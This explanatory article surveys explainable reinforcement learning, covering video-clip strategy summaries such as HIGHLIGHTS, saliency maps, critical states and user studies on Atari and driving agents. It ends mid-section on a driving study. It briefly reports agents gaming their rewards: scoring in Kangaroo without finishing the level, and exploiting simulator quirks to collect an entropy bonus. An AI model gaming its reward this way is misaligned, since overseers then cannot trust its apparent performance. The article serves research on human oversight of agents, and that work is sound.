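# Explaining reinforcement learning agents with behaviour clips and saliency maps

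## Why is it hard to know what a trained agent will do?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make agents, which are programs trained by reward, understandable to the people who build, use or supervise them. An agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and, over millions of repetitions, learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Nobody writes down its behaviour in advance, so there is no description to consult to find out what it will do.

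Researchers have tried two main ways of explaining such an agent to people. One is a strategy summary, a small set of short video clips chosen to show how the agent behaves overall. The other is a saliency map, a heat map over the agent's input that marks the parts that most influenced its output. Some studies combine the two. Most of the founding work appeared between 2017 and 2022 and used small agents that play video games, often Pac-Man.

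### A Pac-Man agent, step by step

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts chase it. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the Atari version of the game. A regular pellet earns 10 points, a power pill 50 and a cherry 100. A power pill also turns the ghosts blue, which lets Pac-Man eat them. The first earns 200 points, and the next three earn 400, 800 and 1,600.

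A state is the situation the agent is in at one step. Here it consists of the last four frames of the game, which the researchers shrink to 84 by 84 pixels and convert to grey. A single frame would not show which way a ghost is moving. The agent then picks one of nine actions (eight joystick directions, or doing nothing), the game repeats that action for four frames, and the next step begins. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through, and a clip is a short stretch of a trajectory.

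The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. The experimenters choose how to calculate it, and a different choice produces an agent that plays differently. For their regular agent, Huber and colleagues used the increase in the game score divided by ten, so a pellet was worth 1. Their second agent received a reward only for power pills. A third received the usual reward but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

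The rule by which an agent picks an action in each state is its policy. In these agents the policy rests on Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which the algorithm known as Q-learning improves these estimates:

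Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far each correction moves the estimate. Suppose the agent's estimate for turning left is 5. It turns left, eats a pellet worth 1 and arrives in a state whose best action has a Q-value of 6. With γ at 0.9, the target for the correction is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 5 to 5.14. After enough such corrections, the agent's policy is to compute the nine Q-values and take the action with the largest.

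### Why nobody can read the policy

That policy takes one line to state, but it explains almost nothing about what the agent will do, because the nine numbers come from a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this design, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layer sizes of the version that later studies adopted. Three layers of small filters (32, then 64, then 64) scan the image, a layer of 512 units combines the results, and a last layer produces the Q-values. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still gives code for the same network.

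With nine actions, those layers hold about 1.69 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each decision, the agent passes 28,224 pixel values through the layers. No weight is labelled something like "ghost" or "flee when cornered", and the program contains no rule about either.

Some Pac-Man agents in this literature are less opaque. The agents in *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) had at most four moves to choose from and received seven hand-made features of the situation instead of pixels. Each Q-value was a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, so a reader could at least inspect the seven weights and the constant. Findings about such agents may not apply to agents trained on pixels.

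A separate line of research avoids the problem by training agents whose policies people can read, such as decision trees or sets of rules. Saulières counts 54 papers on policies of this kind. Clips and saliency maps are meant for explaining networks that already exist.

### Why scores and recordings are not enough

Someone about to rely on an agent may know how well it does on average but not when it will fail. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. The passenger still does not know which situations the car cannot handle, and may find out too late to recover.

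An agent can score well by doing the wrong thing. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that standard agents scored fairly well on the game without completing the level.

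*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested high-scoring agents by making their games easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped the cars. By then the best algorithms had beaten human scores on every Atari game (the plain DQN agents of the Pac-Man studies are much weaker, and play that game worse than an average person). Across fifteen altered games, the most robust of the standard algorithms still lost more than half its performance on ten. About 130 people, who had practised only the original games, did better on thirteen of the fifteen. When the researchers changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, people got worse too, though by less than the agents, so a drop on that game is weaker evidence that an agent had learned the wrong thing. For most of the other games,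 it is hard to explain the result any other way, and the problem was not visible in the original scores.

Another option is to watch the agent play. Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps for each of their agents. At four frames a step and thirty frames a second, the speed of the videos in their study, each recording lasts about 22 minutes. Amir and Amir point out that much of such footage is uninteresting, such as a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, and that viewers may give up or stop paying attention and so miss the states that matter. But cutting the recording down to single moments removes too much, since a viewer learns little from one second of driving. Clips are a compromise that keeps some of what came before and after each moment.

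Watching an agent for longer would not always reveal what it will do, because two agents can look alike while relying on different cues. In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and the correlation between the two heights is above 0.99, so an agent can play well by tracking either one. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, standard agents fell to the level of random play because they had been relying on the opponent's paddle. The researchers also trained an agent without any information about the opponent, and it could play both versions. A spectator watching the two kinds of agent play the ordinary game would have had no reason to suspect a difference, since both played competently.

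### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes an agent's behaviour across many states, while a local explanation concerns a single decision. Strategy summaries are global explanations that represent the whole policy with a few clips of what the agent does, usually at moments when the choice of action matters a great deal. Saliency maps are local, and each map shows what the agent responded to in one state.

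If Pac-Man turns away from a power pill, a clip shows the turn, and a saliency map might mark a ghost near the pill or something else. Huber and colleagues combined the two methods because clips don't show which parts of the screen went into a decision, and a map gives no information about behaviour in other situations.

Watching an agent play and looking at its saliency maps can also lead a viewer to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained a Pong agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they concluded that the agent lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent lined up the shot, the saliency maps highlighted very little besides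 its own paddle, and not even the ball. The researchers then inferred that the agent was exploiting the fully predictable movement of the ball and the opponent. It is contested whether the maps deserved more belief than the first impression.

### Mental models and appropriate trust

A mental model is a person's idea of what the agent is aiming for, what it notices and what it will do. Huber and colleagues note that people form one automatically from watching behaviour. It may well be wrong. The first impression of the Pong kill shot was a mental model held by experts who had built the agent. An explanation is useful to the extent that it corrects wrong mental models.

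It should also affect how far people trust the agent, though more trust is not always better. Researchers in this area borrow their account of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust (overtrust) leads people to misuse the system, and too little (distrust) leads them to leave a useful system idle.

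Lee and See describe real cases of both. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

Trust can be wrong in finer ways too. Resolution is Lee and See's term for how closely a person's trust follows differences in ability. A viewer who trusts a poor Pac-Man agent and a good one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is their term for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system. For example, a passenger might rightly trust a car on an empty highway but keep a hand near the wheel when a pedestrian steps into the road.

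On this account, an explanation that lowers people's trust in a bad agent has worked. A study that reports only that viewers trusted an agent more after seeing an explanation leaves out the important question of whether the agent deserved that trust.

### How researchers test viewers

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers give viewers tasks and look at how they do. Five tasks recur:

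- Predicting the next action: the viewer sees a state and an explanation and picks the agent's next move from a list, a task that Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, link to the question "Why did you take action A?"
- Describing the strategy: in Huber and colleagues' version, the viewer writes a short account of how the agent plays and selects up to three objects, such as power pills or blue ghosts, that mattered most to it.
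- Picking the better agent: the viewer compares summaries of two agents and chooses one to play on the viewer's behalf, with a bonus payment in Huber and colleagues' study for choosing correctly.
- Deciding when to take control: Huang and colleagues show the viewer a particular state and ask whether the viewer would take over from the agent there.
- Naming the agent's goal: Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards (for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly) and asked viewers which goal the agent in front of them was pursuing.

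These tasks measure different things. Next-action prediction is easy to score, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that viewers may guess the answer, and that a single move reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of them to reach its goal. Goal naming covers the agent's long-run behaviour and has a definite right answer, but it requires training a separate agent for every goal on the list. A written description can reveal misunderstandings that multiple-choice questions would miss, but someone has to grade it. Choosing between agents and deciding when to take control come closest to testing appropriate trust, because the viewer has to decide whether to rely on the agent. Someone could do well on one task and badly on another, so any claim that an explanation "helps people understand" an agent depends on which task the viewers did.

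## Which moments of behaviour should a person be shown?

A strategy summary shows viewers very little of what the agent does. Huber and colleagues recorded each agent for 22 minutes and showed people five clips of 21 steps each, a total of 14 seconds. The choice of clips therefore has a lot of influence on what viewers believe about the agent.

Amir and Amir formalised the problem in 2018 as choosing a set T = {t₁, …, tₖ} of k clips from recordings of an agent's runs. Each clip consists of l consecutive states and the action the agent took in each. The budget k represents the viewer's limited time and patience.

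This definition leaves open what makes one set of clips better than another. Amir and Amir showed states in which the choice of action matters most. Other researchers have looked for examples that would let a viewer work out the rest of the policy, or have mixed common moments with rare ones and successes with failures.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir define the importance of a state s as the gap between the agent's best and worst options there:

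I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Both the maximum and the minimum are over the actions a available in s. State importance is therefore the agent's estimate of how much future reward depends on its next action. In Amir and Amir's driving example, which street to turn into is unimportant if the next one gets the car there at about the same time, but whether to leave the highway matters more, because missing the exit can cause a long delay.

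The measure predates the clips, and Saulières traces it to work from 1996. Researchers had also used it to decide when an experienced agent should advise one that was still learning.

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, builds a summary while the agent plays 50 simulated games. It keeps a running list of the last 40 states and actions. It also keeps a priority queue, which here is a store with room for five clips that always gives up its least important clip first. At each step of play, the following happens:

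1. The agent acts, and the algorithm adds the new state and action to the running list, dropping the oldest entry if the list is full.
2. The algorithm computes the importance of the new state.
3. If the queue holds fewer than five clips, or if the new state is more important than the least important one in the queue, the new state gets a place. When the queue is full, the least important clip goes.
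4. Ten steps after accepting a state, the algorithm copies the running list into the new clip. The clip then has 29 steps of lead-up, the important state itself and ten steps of aftermath, which makes 40.
5. After accepting a state, the algorithm considers no other candidate until 50 steps have passed.

The 50-step wait keeps clips from overlapping, but it can also make the algorithm miss important states. If a mildly important state enters the queue and a far more important one comes up 20 steps later, the algorithm passes over the later state, and the current clip ends ten steps before reaching it. Amir and Amir accepted a design of this kind because choosing clips during play takes less time and memory than storing everything. Huber and colleagues avoided the problem by recording the play first and ranking all the states before choosing any.

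Choosing moments by importance alone can also produce a repetitive summary. For example, the five most important moments might be five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (for diversity), which compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already in the summary.

Suppose the clips in the queue have importance scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30, and a new state scores 85 but looks almost the same as the one that scored 90. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the clip that scored 30 with the new one. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state with the similar one and, because 85 is lower than 90, keeps the clip that scored 30, which may be the only one in which Pac-Man eats a power pill.

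This requires a measure of how similar two states are. Huber and colleagues used the distance between the states' raw pixel values. To choose a cut-off, they sampled 1,000 states, measured the distance between every pair, and counted only the closest 3% of pairs as duplicates. They checked by eye that no obvious repeats got through. Pixel distance is a crude measure, since two screens can differ by dozens of pellets in a far corner while Pac-Man is in the same situation in both.

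### Two ways to score importance

The gap between the best and worst action is not the only sensible score. Huber and colleagues replaced it with the gap between the best action and the second-best. The two scores can rank the same states in opposite order, as they do for these two:

| State | Q-values of the four actions | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 11, 10, 2 | 10 | 1 |
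| B | 9, 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 6 |

In state A, three moves are about equally good and one is terrible, such as when a ghost blocks one of four corridors. In state B, only one move is any good, such as when Pac-Man has a single way out. State A ranks first if states are ranked by the difference in value between the best and worst moves, but B ranks first if they are ranked by the difference between the best and second-best moves.

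A clip of state B is probably better evidence of skill than a clip of state A, because an agent choosing moves at random would avoid the bad move in A three times out of four but find the good move in B only one time in four.

Huber and colleagues had a more practical reason for the change. Amir and Amir's agents had at most four moves, but the Atari agents had nine, some of which overlap. In many states "left" and "up-left" do the same thing, so an agent can ignore one of them and lose nothing. Huber and colleagues counted how often their three agents chose each action and found that two were clearly biased against some actions. An agent learns little about an action it hardly ever tries, so its Q-value for that action may be arbitrarily low. Subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest then picks out states in which the estimate for a neglected action happens to be far off.

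Amir and Amir had already warned that their measure might make little sense when many actions are possible, because an agent would never consider the worst one. They suggested looking at the variance of the Q-values instead. But in the example above, variance still ranks A (15.7) ahead of B (6.75), and one arbitrarily low Q-value would inflate the variance too.

Overlapping actions also cause a problem for the newer score. Suppose Pac-Man's only escape is to the left, and both "left" and "up-left" take him there. Both actions have a Q-value of 9 and the other seven have 3. The difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values is then zero, so the state can't get into the summary, even though Pac-Man must go left to escape. Merging actions that have the same effect would fix this, but someone would have to identify them in every state.

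In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) object to the highest-minus-lowest score because, as state A shows, a state can score high even if several of its actions are good. They multiply the score by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal and average the result over a whole run.

Clifford and colleagues tried this in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, on a pool of good and bad runs from all stages of training. The top five runs by the new score averaged 207 points and 319 steps. The top five by the highest-minus-lowest score averaged 117 points, and all of them hit the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, the difference was tiny (68.8 steps against 70). They did not test the method on people. Finding an agent's best runs is also different from showing what the agent is like, because a summary made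 up of best runs would make a poor agent look better than it is.

A more serious problem is that all of these scores use the agent's own estimates. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will give similar Q-values to every move when a ghost is next to it. The state then scores as unimportant, and the summary leaves out the moment that would have shown what the agent had not learned. Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and suggest pooling the scores of several agents. Huang and colleagues' critical states, in which the agent strongly prefers one or a few actions, have the same limitation.

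### Whether viewers could pick the better agent

Amir and Amir tested their summaries by asking people to pick the better of two agents. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

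In the first experiment, forty people each judged all three pairs of agents with each of three kinds of summary. One kind came from HIGHLIGHTS. Another, called Random, took five clips at random from the agent's play, so common situations dominated (later papers call this a likelihood-based summary). The third, called First, showed the first five clips of play, roughly what a viewer would see by watching from the start until time ran out.

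People chose correctly most often with HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir plotted the rates of correct choices and reported the differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of right choices for each wrong one. The odds were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with Random, and 12.09 times as high as with First. For example, if viewers of the Random clips had been right 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that HIGHLIGHTS viewers were right 78% of the time.

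HIGHLIGHTS gave people a clear advantage over Random only when they compared the medium agent with the best one. It was not significantly better for the weakest and medium agents, which were the hardest to tell apart because only 470 points separated them. It was also not significantly better for the easiest pair, where random clips were enough to show the difference. (In their 2021 description of the experiment, Huber and colleagues name the medium and best agents as the hardest pair in the text, but the weakest and medium in a caption, which matches the original.)

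The First summaries, which showed unedited behaviour from the opening minutes, misled people most on the pair that should have been easiest, the weakest agent against the best. Amir and Amir think this is because the best agent took more risks early in the game. One participant wrote that its risky turns would end its play before the other agent's.

The second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced First with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Both versions of the algorithm beat Random, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and this time the advantage did not detectably depend on which agents people were comparing. The finding that people judge agents more accurately from important moments than from random ones is therefore fairly solid for these three agents.

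The evidence that variety helps is weaker. Participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, with an odds ratio of 4.2. Participants using plain HIGHLIGHTS also did worse on that pair than those in the first experiment, but the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV remained significant when Amir and Amir combined the HIGHLIGHTS data from both experiments.

The participants' explanations suggest another reason for caution. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a clip in which a ghost catches Pac-Man, and people often mentioned that death when they explained their choice, though the medium agent presumably gets caught too. Five clips don't show how common each event is, and Amir and Amir worry that viewers will give single events too much or too little weight.

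Participants also rated which kind of summary was more helpful for judging an agent. In the first experiment, they significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only when the summaries showed the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the best agent may have had more skills to show, such as luring ghosts towards a power pill before eating it, or that the weaker agents' Q-values may have been less accurate, so the algorithm chose worse moments. If the second explanation is right, summaries would be least informative for the agents that most need checking for faults.

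### Choosing examples by what viewers will infer

Nothing in HIGHLIGHTS depends on how viewers think. A rival approach, which goes back to *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), begins with a guess about how a person would generalise from a few examples, and then looks for the examples that would lead such a person closest to the truth. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the goal as follows:

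choose T, with |T| = k, to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the agent's real policy and T is a set of k states with the agent's action in each. M is a model of how the viewer reasons, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that viewer would reconstruct from T. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

The answer then depends on M, for which Lage and colleagues compared two candidates. The first is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. A viewer who reasons this way sees Pac-Man pass up a row of pellets to reach a power pill, concludes that the agent values power pills highly, and predicts its next move by asking what something with that goal would do. The second is imitation learning, which doesn't involve goals. The viewer finds the most similar situation in the summary and assumes that the agent will do the same thing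 again.

The two models call for different examples. For a viewer who infers goals, a good example rules out many possible rewards. Suppose the agent moves on a grid of coloured tiles and gets a reward of w₁ for each green tile and w₂ for each red one. It crosses three green tiles and one red tile when it could have crossed a single green tile instead. If it chose well, 3w₁ + w₂ is at least w₁, so 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. The viewer now knows that if red tiles are bad, they are at most twice as bad as green tiles are good. Each demonstration adds such constraints, and the algorithm keeps adding the most useful demonstrations until they imply as much about the reward as the full policy would.

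For a viewer who imitates, the algorithm treats the states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. It spreads the known actions along these links to predict the actions in states the viewer has not seen. In each round, it adds the example that would leave the fewest wrong predictions in the other states.

Lage and colleagues first tried both kinds of summary on simulated viewers. They used a 9-by-9 grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man maze, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which an agent uses six blood measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs. The simulated viewers usually did much worse with a summary that wasn't designed for them. On the nine HIV questions later put to people, they got 67% and 78% right with the matching summary and 33% with the other one. On the nine grid questions, they got 78% and 100% right with the matching summary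 and 11% and 22% with the other. The Pac-Man maze was a partial exception, because simulated viewers who inferred goals did about as well with either kind.

The researchers then recruited 147 people. Each person saw one kind of summary, for either the grid or the HIV simulator (with the names of the disease and drugs disguised). They then predicted the agent's action in nine new states and explained in writing how they had decided.

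With the HIV simulator, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test among the examples. One person described reasoning about goals. Participants who saw the summary designed for imitators got 45% of the predictions right, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for random guessing. The summary that matched how people were thinking therefore helped, although even the better group got only about four questions out of nine right.

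On the grid, 27% of people described inferring a goal (for instance, that the computer was always heading for a blue square) and 15% described imitation. The other explanations were too vague to classify. People did about as well with one type of summary (38% correct) as with the other (37%), where guessing would give 20%. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right and those who described imitation got 27%, but the groups were small (20 and 11 people) and self-selected, and the people who inferred goals may have been more careful. The people who inferred goals did no better with the summary designed for them than with the other.

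So the study supports the claim that people reason differently in different settings, but a mismatched summary hurt them only in the HIV setting. Lage and colleagues had picked summaries and test questions for which a mismatch made a large difference to the simulated viewers, so the effect had a good chance of appearing on the grid too. The written answers suggest that it may not have appeared there because people used ideas that neither model of the viewer includes. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to tile colours. Others judged the HIV charts by their overall shape.

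*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later method that starts with an estimate of what a particular viewer thinks the reward might be. It chooses the demonstration that would teach that viewer most, updates the estimate and repeats. The first demonstrations involve few features of the reward, and later ones gradually introduce the rest.

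Even so, the viewer may not learn what the model predicts. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) adds tests along the way, with feedback and extra instruction for people who get something wrong. In a user study, this reduced the regret in people's test answers (roughly, the reward lost compared with the best answers) by 43% relative to a baseline. However, it requires much more effort from the viewer than watching five clips.

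### Common, rare, good and bad moments

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, took another route. They doubted that any single score could pick the right moments, and drew up a list of properties that might make a moment worth showing:

- Frequency: the agent visits the state very often or very rarely.
- Certainty: the agent nearly always does the same thing in the state, or spreads its choices over many actions.
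- Value: the agent rates the state at least as highly as every state that can follow it (a local maximum), or no higher than any of them (a local minimum).
- Sequence: the clip follows the agent's most likely path from a local minimum to a local maximum, and so shows it getting out of trouble.

They tested these on Frogger, a game in which the player steers frogs across a busy road and then over floating logs to reach lily pads. Two of their three agents had deliberate defects. The optimised agent reached level 4.6 on average. The high-vision agent could see cars from too far away, which made it so cautious on the road that it kept running out of moves and averaged level 2. During training, the fear-water agent had received such a large penalty for drowning that it never jumped onto a log and never got past level 1.

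Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. The researchers made eleven kinds of summary, most of them with four clips of about five seconds. Each participant saw six kinds, always with videos of all three agents together, and believed that the players were human. Participants judged where on the screen each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers compared these answers with the agents' records on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

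One-sided summaries misled people. Clips of the high-vision agent's best moments gave viewers a badly wrong idea of where it spent its time (0.70), while clips of its uncertain moments gave them a nearly correct one (0.04). Clips of only low points made the optimised agent look worse than it was and led viewers to think all three players failed about equally.

Viewers who saw only frequent moments ranked the three players by level almost perfectly (0.00) but badly misjudged which of them needed help (0.73). Adding rare moments brought both figures to 0.06. The ranking result does not necessarily conflict with Amir and Amir's finding that random clips do worse than important ones, because the Frogger agents differed greatly in ability. Random clips were also good enough for the easiest pair of Pac-Man agents.

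More variety was not always better. A summary with one clip of each of the six types led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture confused people, and that the clips of rare and uncertain situations made the agents seem worse than they were. A single long clip of an agent going from a low point to a high point led to better judgements and the highest confidence.

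Viewers' answers about where the fear-water agent needed practice were scored against the number of times it died in each part of the screen. The answers were far from this record whichever clips viewers saw (between 0.44 and 0.80), but that does not show that they missed the agent's problem. The agent never died in the river because it never went in, and cars killed it while it lingered on the near side. A viewer who correctly answered that it needed practice on the river would therefore have scored worse.

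With eleven kinds of summary, several questions and about 42 responses for each kind, some of the good scores are probably luck. The finding that no kind of summary worked for every agent and every question is safer than any ranking of the eleven. None of the eleven used highest minus lowest, the measure HIGHLIGHTS uses, so we can't tell from this study how HIGHLIGHTS would have compared.

It is also unclear how well the method transfers to larger games. The Frogger agents saw only four features, each with six possible values, so there were at most 1,296 states and the researchers could count visits to each. An agent that plays from pixels almost never sees the same state twice. Sequeira and Gervasio propose using another model to estimate how familiar a state is instead.

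### Whether to choose the clips in advance at all

All of these methods select the clips for the viewer. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares HIGHLIGHTS with ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people ask for clips of particular kinds of behaviour. In a small study where participants had to find out what was wrong with an agent, those using ASQ-IT scored higher. The five who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos were more frustrated and less confident, and only one of them changed her first guess, to a worse one. Five people are too few to measure the size of the difference, but there is a plausible explanation for it. Someone with a suspicion about an agent wants to see situations that would test it, and those may not be the ones that the agent's Q-values mark as important.

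Viewers also have to find the pattern in the clips themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to find it instead. Fifty episodes of an agent's play in small grid puzzles were converted into written descriptions, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised how the agent behaved. Participants preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents at least as well from the summaries as from the videos. The summaries also largely agreed with those of six reinforcement learning experts. The method needs a program that can describe every observation in words, which is much easier to write for a grid of keys and doors than for a camera image.

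## Can clips tell people when to rely on an agent, and which agent to prefer?

Someone offered a ride in a self-driving car has to decide whether to get in and when to take the wheel, while a buyer has to decide which of two cars drives better. People can get a good general sense of an agent from a few clips and still make these decisions badly. Researchers have therefore designed clips for each decision and tested whether people who watch them choose well.

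### Two definitions of a critical state

In 2018, Huang and colleagues proposed helping the passenger make these decisions by showing how the agent acts in its critical states, where it strongly prefers one or a few actions to the rest. They define these states in two ways.

One definition of a critical state needs only the policy, and suits agents that pick their actions at random according to set probabilities. It counts a state as critical if the entropy of those probabilities is below some threshold t. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads probability across its actions. With four actions, it is 2 bits if all are equally likely, and only about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each.

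The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where the mean is over all the available actions. An agent that picked its next action at random could expect the mean, so the difference is the agent's own estimate of how much one random move would cost.

Of the two states used earlier to compare measures of importance, this score ranks B first. State A has Q-values of 12, 11, 10 and 2, with a mean of 8.75, so its score is 3.25. State B has Q-values of 9, 3, 3 and 3, with a mean of 4.5, so its score is also 4.5. The gap between the best and second-best actions also ranks B first, but HIGHLIGHTS would rank A first.

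Subtracting the mean also works better when actions overlap. In the earlier example of Pac-Man's escape, where two actions have a Q-value of 9 and seven have 3, the score is 4.67 instead of zero. This is close to the 5.33 it would be if only one action led to the escape.

The entropy definition can fail for an agent that learns only to maximise reward, because the agent may end up choosing a single action with near certainty everywhere, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training with Soft Actor-Critic, which adds a bonus for entropy to the reward at each step, so the agent learns to act randomly only where the choice of action makes little difference. They still found the Q-value definition more reliable, because agents sometimes learned to collect the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For instance, if a simulator caps steering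 commands at some limit, an agent can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing how the car moves.

### When the user should take control

Huang and colleagues assume that the user knows the task and has an opinion about which states are critical. Before relying on the agent, the user watches how it acts in the states it treats as critical and looks for three kinds of error. The agent may take a wrong action. It may miss a critical state, for example if a car does not treat stopping at a red light as important. Or it may treat a state as critical when it isn't, for example if a car treats slowing down as vital when the next vehicle is still far ahead. Any of these errors is a reason not to use the agent.

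If nothing looks wrong, the user lets the agent run and supervises it. Every state that comes up then falls into one of three cases:

- The user does not consider the state critical. Any action will do, so the user should leave the agent alone.
- Both the user and the agent consider the state critical. The user has already watched the agent act in such states and approved, and should trust it.
- The user considers the state critical but the agent does not. The user should take control at once.

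Suppose a car's critical states include red lights and pedestrians on a crosswalk, but not pedestrians elsewhere on the road. A passenger who has seen clips of these states can relax at crosswalks and get ready to brake when somebody steps into the road between crosswalks. Someone who had not seen the clips could not tell these two situations apart, and would either interfere too often or step in too late.

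The argument relies on a difficult inference, since the user has to judge from a handful of clips whether the agent would consider some new state critical. The advice for the third case is also cautious. Some of these interventions will be unnecessary, because an agent with only a slight preference for the right action will still take it. That seems reasonable in a car, where a missed intervention is far worse than an extra one.

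### What people did in Pong

Huang and colleagues first studied how people react to each kind of error, using the game of Pong and 72 participants from Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at six situations and said in which ones a particular move was critical. They agreed on two, both with the ball about to reach the agent's paddle.

The researchers then divided the participants into six groups. One group learned only that the agent wins 95% of the time. Each of the other five saw a set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand to contain at most one error. One set had no errors, one lacked a critical state, one contained a wrong action, and two contained an unnecessary state, clearly so in one set and less so in the other. Finally, participants rated the agent and went through the six situations again, saying whether they would take control in each.

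Seeing a wrong action had a strong effect. Participants who saw one trusted the agent less, were less willing to use it and were more inclined to think it needed help than those who saw the error-free set (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing and superfluous critical states did not significantly change any rating.

People's decisions about taking control only partly fit the three-case argument. They mostly intervened in the two critical situations and left the agent alone in the others, which fits. But almost half of those who had seen the error-free set still took control in a critical situation, where, according to the argument, they should have trusted the agent because they had just watched it handle similar ones correctly. They tended to intervene less than people who had only heard about the 95% win rate. People who had seen a set with a missing or superfluous state tended to intervene a little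 more than those with the error-free set, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

With about twelve people in each group, the study could detect only large effects. It shows that people react to a visible mistake, which is not very surprising. It gives much weaker evidence that they notice what is missing, or that they stop interfering once they have seen the agent do well.

### What people did with two driving agents

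No real agent produced the Pong clips. For their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two agents to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway seen from above. Agent A trained for 10,000 iterations and agent B for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, A once every 700 steps and B once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the agents could steer but not brake. But B also failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle.

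To choose the clips, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's driving and kept the 1,000 states with the highest criticality scores. They sorted these into ten clusters of similar situations, which is another way to avoid repetition, and showed what the agent did in the most critical state of each cluster. They judged similarity by the activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's network instead of by raw pixels. A's ten critical states all looked reasonable, but B's included at least two superfluous ones and showed easier driving on average.

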